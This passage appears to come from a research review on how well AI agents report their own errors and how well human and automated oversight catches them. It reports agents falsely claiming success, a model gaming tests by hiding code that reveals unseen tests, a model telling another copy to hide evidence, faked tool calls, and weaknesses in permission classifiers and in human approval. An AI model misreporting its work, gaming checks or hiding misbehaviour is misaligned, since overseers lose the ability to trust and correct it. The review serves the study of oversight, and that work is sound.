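| Predicted before starting | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after finishing | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after finishing, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The estimates made during the work fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. They look better than the other estimates, but Claude's 17% was only more pessimistic, not better informed. At every stage, the estimates were poor at separating successes from failures. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it, so seeing the finished code did not help. With only 100 tasks, the differences between these figures could be due to chance, but the overconfidence is far too large to be.

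Telling the assessor to look for bugs helped in some cases. In one task, the ordinary assessor gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting assessor found that a later function would still drop the new field and put the chance at 25%. The change failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered confidence equally on good and bad work. Kaddour and colleagues could improve that model's calibration far more by rescaling its ordinary estimates, but rescaling adds no information about which results are wrong.

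Agents that assess themselves as they work show similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models for their confidence after every tool call on 499 coding tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they went on. Models that reasoned at length were no better than the others. The Sonnet models' rising confidence seems to contradict the fall that Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5, but their mid-task prompt asked about signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt.

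Language models compare better with people in studies of question answering. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and others on trivia and the interpretation of drawings, in which models ranked their own answers by how likely they were to be right about as well as people did, or better. This gives reason to question the assumption that a human worker would know when they were wrong. But a trivia question has one answer and no intermediate steps, and nobody has run the same comparison on long coding tasks, where human baselines would be expensive.

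Training can make an agent better at telling its successes from its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its confidence matched the outcomes of its recorded attempts in three simulated environments. The model's AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from recognising which tasks it would fail, and the model was much less able to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Its confidence would therefore help an owner decide which tasks to delegate, but not whether to accept a particular result.

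### Correcting errors along the way

Early studies of self-correction mostly used reasoning questions, with no outside feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of correction does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model tested corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's errors were probably harder to spot, but it made far fewer of them. It was right 94% of the time before correction, compared with 66% for GPT-3.5, so it would have been left with about 5 errors per 100 questions, compared with about 25 for GPT-3.5.

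Agents get feedback from their surroundings and correct many of their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors. When they visibly recognised an error, they usually did so within about one step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

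The agent completed the task in 60% of runs where it recovered from every error, 18.0% where it recovered from some, and 20.6% where it recovered from none. Part of that gap must come from easier tasks, where both recovery and completion are more likely. Even so, correcting most errors apparently helped little if one remained.

These results are consistent with the poor forecasts if agents mainly notice visible errors. Text typed into the wrong box is visible on the next screen, but a flaw in a finished program may not appear until someone runs the right test. An email sent to the wrong client doesn't look wrong on the screen either, and by the time the agent notices the mistake, it is too late to recover.

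### Stopping and asking

To decide well whether to attempt a task, an agent has to judge its chance of success accurately. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts for small programming jobs, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated confidence, but that confidence was too high. After several failures, some models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined more jobs and earned more, though they got little or no better at telling which jobs they could do.

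Asking about unclear instructions is harder still, because the agent first has to notice that something is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. An unclear goal cut task completion by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

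Some of that fall was inevitable, because the scoring included rules that nobody had told the agents. More importantly, the agents carried on to the end as if nothing were wrong. Huang and colleagues estimated that most of the violations would have remained even if every request for clarification had received a full answer. The agents had mainly asked about things that were stopping them from finishing. How often they asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a developer could change it without retraining the model.

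An agent can also ask for clarification too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a task, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, asking produced worse results than never asking.

Training also helps an agent judge when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask questions, which did so on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods that asked about equally often varied widely in how often they were right, so frequent questions are not a sign of good judgement. The test covered questions asked before answering, which are easier to get right than a decision to stop halfway through a job.

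### False reports of success

An absent owner often reads only the agent's final message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using eight models. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed success, for example by reporting a refund that the database had no record of. In another 44% the agent admitted the failure, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of false claims ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason at length.

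Most conversations succeeded, so 6% of all conversations ended in a false claim. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, 3% of failures ended in a false claim, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. Advani warns that a single domain can't show that checking caused the difference.

Agents did much worse on long reading tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review collections of files that fitted in their context windows and to report what they had covered. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. This share ranged from 59%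 for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents admitted a gap in their review in 152 runs and gave no such warning in 988. Of those 988 reviews, 622 (63%) were incomplete, so the absence of a warning was weak evidence that a review was complete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their owners at least knew that the review was partial.

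Smyth and colleagues made the file collections demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so 68% should not be taken as the rate for ordinary work. But the problem isn't confined to weak models, since among incomplete runs, more capable models in the same family were no more honest.

Training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet they gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

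### When a passing score is false

An agent can also make a failure look like a success by gaming the test. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed tests it was not supposed to see. METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and scoring them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

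METR considers none of these figures robust. An owner who checks only whether the tests passed is in effect using the same scoring method that produced the last figure.

The model also concealed misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the behaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, outsiders would therefore need to see how the developer had achieved this to tell whether the model had improved or was avoiding detection.

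### Using a second model as a checker

A common remedy is to have another model check the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that, according to run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheap model from another developer was no better than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6. This is a single-author preprint, and the records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

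A checker is most valuable when it makes different errors from the agent. Suppose each of them is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases, and those errors get through. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation *ρ* of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges. With that correlation and an error rate *e*, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

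*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*) = 0.01 + 0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 2.9%.

Nearly three times as many errors get through as the owner would expect from independent checkers.

Studies disagree on whether using a checker from another company avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and that more accurate models did too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three frontier models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

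These findings may not conflict, because an overlap that looks small can still be several times what chance would produce. If two judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.21, both will be wrong in about 17% of the cases where at least one is wrong, compared with 5% if their errors were independent.

A checker can share an agent's errors even if a different developer built it. If it knows only the written request, it will miss the same unstated rule that the agent missed, and reading the agent's own account can also mislead it. Advani had five models judge whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and none got an AUROC above 0.65 under any prompt, because they treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83. When each method flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier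 caught 72% of the failures that agents had presented as successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, the classifier needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, and half of its flags were false alarms.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure before the work began on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. When told to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. An owner who trusted the models whenever all three agreed would have been wrong most of the time in both cases.

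### Protected tests and evidence of completion

A harness can prevent the crudest kind of cheating by keeping tests and their expected outputs where the agent has no write access. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing either one among the ways coding agents can pass tests without doing the work.

The agent can still write code that fits only the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (2026) found agents that passed visible tests by memorising them in lookup tables instead of building the software. Some tests therefore have to be hidden as well as protected, and GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions show that they have to be hidden carefully. Even well-designed tests can miss faults that nobody thought to check for.

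Requiring evidence addresses false reports more directly. Smyth and colleagues used an agent's recorded tool calls to work out which files it had opened, without relying on its report. A harness could do the same and accept a review as complete only once the agent had opened every file. For the inbox, it could count how many of the 4,000 messages the agent had fetched.

Evidence of what an agent did has to come from the harness, because an agent can fabricate its own. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear signs of faked tool calls. The evidence also has to show how much the agent read, because in 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they covered less than half of the lines. Even a detailed log can show that the agent read a message before deleting it, but not whether deleting it was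 the right decision.

### Frequent flagged errors and rare silent ones

The argument against unsupervised delegation treats noticing errors as more important than avoiding them. An invented comparison shows when that is right. One agent fails at 200 of 1,000 tasks but flags 190 of the failures, along with 40 sound results. Another fails at only 30 and flags none. Checking a flagged result costs $20, abandoning a failed task costs $80, and a silent error does harm *H*. The first agent's errors cost

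230 × $20 + 190 × $80 + 10*H* = $19,800 + 10*H*,

and the second agent's cost 30*H*. The agent that fails more often is cheaper to use whenever a silent error costs more than $990. At $5,000 per error, the totals are $69,800 and $150,000. For harmless work, such as drafting summaries, the second agent is clearly better.

The rate of silent errors, those the agent doesn't flag, is *q*(1 − *r*), where *q* is the overall error rate and *r* is the share of errors the agent flags. Halving the overall error rate reduces silent errors as much as halving the unflagged share, and it also leaves the owner with less to check. However, an owner can learn from flagged errors which tasks to stop delegating, but may not discover silent ones until a client complains.

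The first agent also flags a larger share of its errors than current agents did in these tests. If it flagged only 8 in 30, as in the earlier example, about 147 of its 200 errors would go unflagged, nearly five times as many as the second agent's.

A flag must also stop the action it concerns. If an agent logs that it is unsure about a reply but sends it anyway, the owner will see the note in the morning, after the client has read the email.

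## How much human supervision catches

An agent's flag helps only if the person reading it judges it correctly, and without a flag, that person has to find the problem alone. Premise 5 depends on people catching enough harmful errors under these conditions to justify the time they spend. Recent studies suggest that they often don't, at least when they supervise by approving commands one at a time.

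### What each kind of supervision lets a person see

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed what it had done. Many harnesses also require approval before particular actions. Except for setting limits, each of these methods requires a person to judge a particular piece of work, and each gives that person different information.

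| Kind of supervision | What the person can see | What the person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command, before it runs | Whether the steps add up to the right task |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps and some of the assumptions, before anything changes | What the agent does when a step fails |
| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Actions in order, as they happen | Anything that finishes before the person can react |
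| Checking the result | The finished work | Side effects elsewhere, and steps the agent skipped |

Approving a plan in advance would not have prevented Claude's attempt to publish an internal report on a public site. The user would have approved a plan to upload the report to the internal drive, and Claude turned to the public site only after that upload failed. A person approving each action could have stopped the attempt, but might not notice that a mail agent had misunderstood its whole job, because each move of an email between folders looks reasonable on its own.

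Watching an agent prevents harm only if the person watching can intervene in time. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting mail but could not stop it from her phone. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested action-by-action approval in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

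The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Fatigue only partly explains why the testers approved dangerous commands. If they had kept catching these commands at their early rate, they would still have approved 83% of them. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it placed the command at random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

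The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. So a person clicking through prompts added almost nothing to the automated check, at least in this study.

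### How far the result carries over

Anthropic sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, which is a reason for caution. But the company has also published less flattering figures about the same classifier, including the 17% of real overeager actions that an earlier version let through.

A more important limit is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. An engineer whose production database was at risk would probably read more carefully, but the study can't show how much more.

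The testers also lacked an owner's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what the request meant. The person who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether that included the copies on the shared server, but a tester hired to look at an unfamiliar project does not. The study therefore provides little evidence about ambiguous actions, where an owner's review should be most useful. It used commands that a stranger could have recognised as dangerous, and most testers approved them anyway.

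Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is consistent with this. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, and the rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity. But a model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have been doing different work.

Flagging could also distort the comparison, because if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions falls even though no harm has been prevented. But auto mode also lets sessions run longer without interruption. That gives an agent more chances to do harm, which would tend to make auto mode look worse. The comparison is useful supporting evidence, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference.

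### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. It takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The tester study is much better evidence, because it shows what people did when the right answer was to refuse.

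The rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, because a user who rejects a plan may have spotted a danger or may simply prefer a different design. The rate does show that people read plans and are willing to disagree with them, which the approval rate for single commands does not show. To find out whether people also catch more harm when reviewing plans, someone would have to insert a dangerous step into a plan and count how many users objected, as Anthropic did with commands.

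Part of the difference probably comes from what the user is asked to review and when. A plan describes an approach in ordinary language, and the user has usually just been thinking about the task. A permission prompt may contain a long shell command and arrive while the user is doing something else. The user has also approved many similar prompts before without harm.

Many users no longer decide whether to approve each shell command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point used bypass mode or told the harness not to ask again about shell commands. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

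### How the automated check decides

In auto mode, the harness allows some actions without consulting the classifier. According to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, these include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project, since the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to the classifier.

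The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. However, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

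The decision has two stages. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass makes the check tolerable but lets more overeager actions through. The right-hand column comes from only 52 actions, so the 95% interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a miss rate of 81% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous requests. They attribute this to the different workload and partly to file edits that never reach the classifier.

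Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the second-round attacks, so the improvement was not just memorisation.

A separate test covered prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to redirect the agent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 such attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI's equivalent check made more difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from 19% with full access to 5.8% with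 automatic review.

Anthropic's engineering post concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The evidence favours the classifier over the way people usually approve commands, but doesn't show how it compares with the best human review.

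### Finding mistakes in finished work

Checking a result is also harder than it sounds. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve participants using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. Together with the agent, they got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to compile a list of recipes, and ten of twelve to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

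In the pizza order that went wrong, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser, which was also on the screen, showed that only two had been added.

The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. More detail about an agent's reasoning can therefore make people trust it more without helping them catch its mistakes.

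For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, the extra confidence in wrong answers suggests that a better display may not solve the problem.

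Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some of their interviewees treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and they describe the general aim as efficient rather than perfect supervision. All 17 interviewees were experienced users of agents, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews suggest that even people who understand the technology well don't review everything, but they can't show how many errors such shortcuts let through.

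Supervisors may also be better at preventing problems than at correcting them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate computers. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct those actions. This favours limits and plans, which apply before anything goes wrong, over relying on someone to notice a problem and intervene.

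### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Claude. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026, when Claude Code still asked users to approve actions by default.

Claude typically worked unattended for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, and then fell somewhat.

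Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching for moments when they need to step in.

That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how much harm people prevent. New users can object when a prompt appears, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may bring harder work, which needs more correction. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Estimating the share of errors people catch would also require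 knowing how many they miss.

Claude often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and sometimes to get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the AM-Bench experiments, agents mainly asked about what prevented them from finishing, so frequent questions offer only limited reassurance.

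Of the tool calls made by customer-built agents, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Both figures are probably too high as measures of human supervision. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People also seemed to be less involved in harder work, with some form of human involvement appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

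Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. An agent that answers mail will surely make far more of these calls than one that edits code. If they were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

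Anthropic concludes from these data that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, whereas the longest stretches in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude, in which the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

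The comparison with METR is weak because METR's time horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long an agent runs. Anthropic notes that the two measures are not directly comparable. Zhu and Cai add that many deployments require a success rate above 50%.

The staff data are better evidence, but they show only that people intervened less as results improved, which is what we would expect if the models were getting better. They don't show that the results would have held up with even fewer interventions, because success may have depended on the remaining 3.3. Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session can succeed at its task while doing damage elsewhere.

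People give agents freedom on the work they expect to go well, so good results there are weak evidence of how agents would do on the work people keep under close control. The overhang is probably real for some coding tasks, where tests and version control make mistakes easy to find and undo. Showing that it also exists in client correspondence or financial work would require evidence from those fields, but nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's customer data came from software engineering.

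### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues set out her argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator with the rare, difficult cases. The operator therefore practises less and knows less about the current situation, and becomes less prepared for failures as the automation improves.

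A business owner who answers every client's email knows which client is impatient and what was promised last month. After an agent has written the replies for six months, the owner no longer knows these things. When the agent then passes on a message it can't deal with, the owner needs that knowledge to answer it well.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. They expect supervisors to lose both attention and skill, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as success when training models, the models will learn from tired reviewers to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which reviewers will approve even more readily.

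The evidence on agents is uneven. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's tester study supports the claim about attention, although it is uncertain who reached the later prompts. Research on other automated systems also supports the claim, including work on boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

The claim that supervisors lose skill has much less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and a study that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither involved supervising an agent. Their evidence on agents is largely the 17 interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, a workshop paper on how engineers engage with coding agents, and personal accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. The workshop paper appears to be the formative study that *Plans They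 Abandon, Reports They Author* describes as having four participants, whose engagement declined as the task went on. None of these sources followed supervisors long enough to measure whether they lose skill, and Mitchell and colleagues call for more empirical research on the question.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while keeping track of a whole plan. This explains why supervising an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. The experienced users in Anthropic's data did change how they supervised, but nobody has shown whether they became better at it.

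Even if the claim about skill is correct, it is a poor argument for removing supervision. In the colonoscopy and essay studies, people had AI help with the work itself. An owner who hands over a task completely also stops doing the work, and stops reading the output, so full autonomy would presumably erode the owner's skill at least as quickly and leave nobody able to notice.

### What to do when review is weak

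Suppose a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful errors, as the testers did, instead of the 60% in the earlier invented example. At a 2% error rate, the $20 review would prevent only $13.60 of expected harm, so it would not be worth doing. But the agent would still lose $20 per task without review, so the owner should find a better form of review or not delegate the task. Dropping the weak review makes sense only if the agent is safe enough to work unsupervised, as it would be at a 1% error rate, when it would make $30 per task.

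The most obvious improvement is to ask people to approve fewer actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a harness that held only those for approval would interrupt its user once in every 125 actions. Prompts would be rare enough to deserve attention. The harness would still need a reliable way to identify irreversible actions, and fixed rules for sending, deleting and paying are safer than the agent's own judgement.

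Automating the rest seems reasonable for ordinary coding work. An agent whose actions are reviewed only by a classifier is fully autonomous under the earlier definition, because no person is involved before the effects occur. But for commands like those in the tester study, it appears to be safer than an agent supervised by someone who clicks through prompts. Premise 5 is therefore weak for approving routine commands. It is stronger for plans and for high-stakes actions that a person reviews carefully, although nobody has yet measured either as thoroughly.

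Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. This is safe only if the changes don't take effect until the reviewer approves them. A monitor could also point the reviewer to the decisions that need checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether a monitor can find these decisions, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup, before the user complains about them.

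An owner can measure how well any of these arrangements works by planting known errors. Airport security tests baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of threats into their X-ray displays. If a reviewer caught 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. That is imprecise, but enough to rule out the 60% the owner may have assumed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missed errors trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

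Some tasks will still be too hard for either a person or a classifier to check well enough. A reviewer who doesn't know a client's history can't tell whether a promised refund is appropriate, and neither can a classifier that reads only the owner's instructions. Until someone who knows the history has time to read the replies, the mail agent should be able to draft them but not send them.

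## The productivity case for more autonomy

A mail agent that may draft replies but not send them leaves its owner with a pile of drafts, and clients wait until somebody has read them. The argument for letting the agent send them itself is mainly about productivity, and it has four premises:

The productivity argument for more autonomy is that agents produce valuable work, but human attention limits how much of it anyone can use. Supervising agents less would relieve that limit, and on this argument the extra output would be worth more than the extra harm.

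Waiting for approval also delays work, and a company that supervises its agents more than its rivals do may lose business to them.

Most of the evidence concerns premise A, because most studies compare people who use agents with people who don't. Testing premise C would require comparing agent users who supervise their agents to different degrees. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to oversee agents' work, and each piece takes ten minutes of approval prompts along the way and 30 minutes to check at the end. The reviewer can handle nine pieces a day, or twelve without the prompts, which is a third more. Dropping the final check as well would remove the limit, but then no person would see the work before it took effect.

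### What agents add to output

In the best-known early study, a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) then repeated the trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

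METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, so the true gain is likely to be larger than the trial found. Both trials compared work with AI tools to work without them, so they measured the gain from using AI.

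People's own estimates are higher. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents judged that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used records rather than opinions to study 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the program) per engineer within a year.

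| | Earlier in the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 | $856 |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but AI may not account for all of it. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same months, was a 46% gain. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller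 pieces.

Most of the gain came from projects started since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant. The company also put no limit on spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of a program.

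| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents that work alone until the task is done | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |

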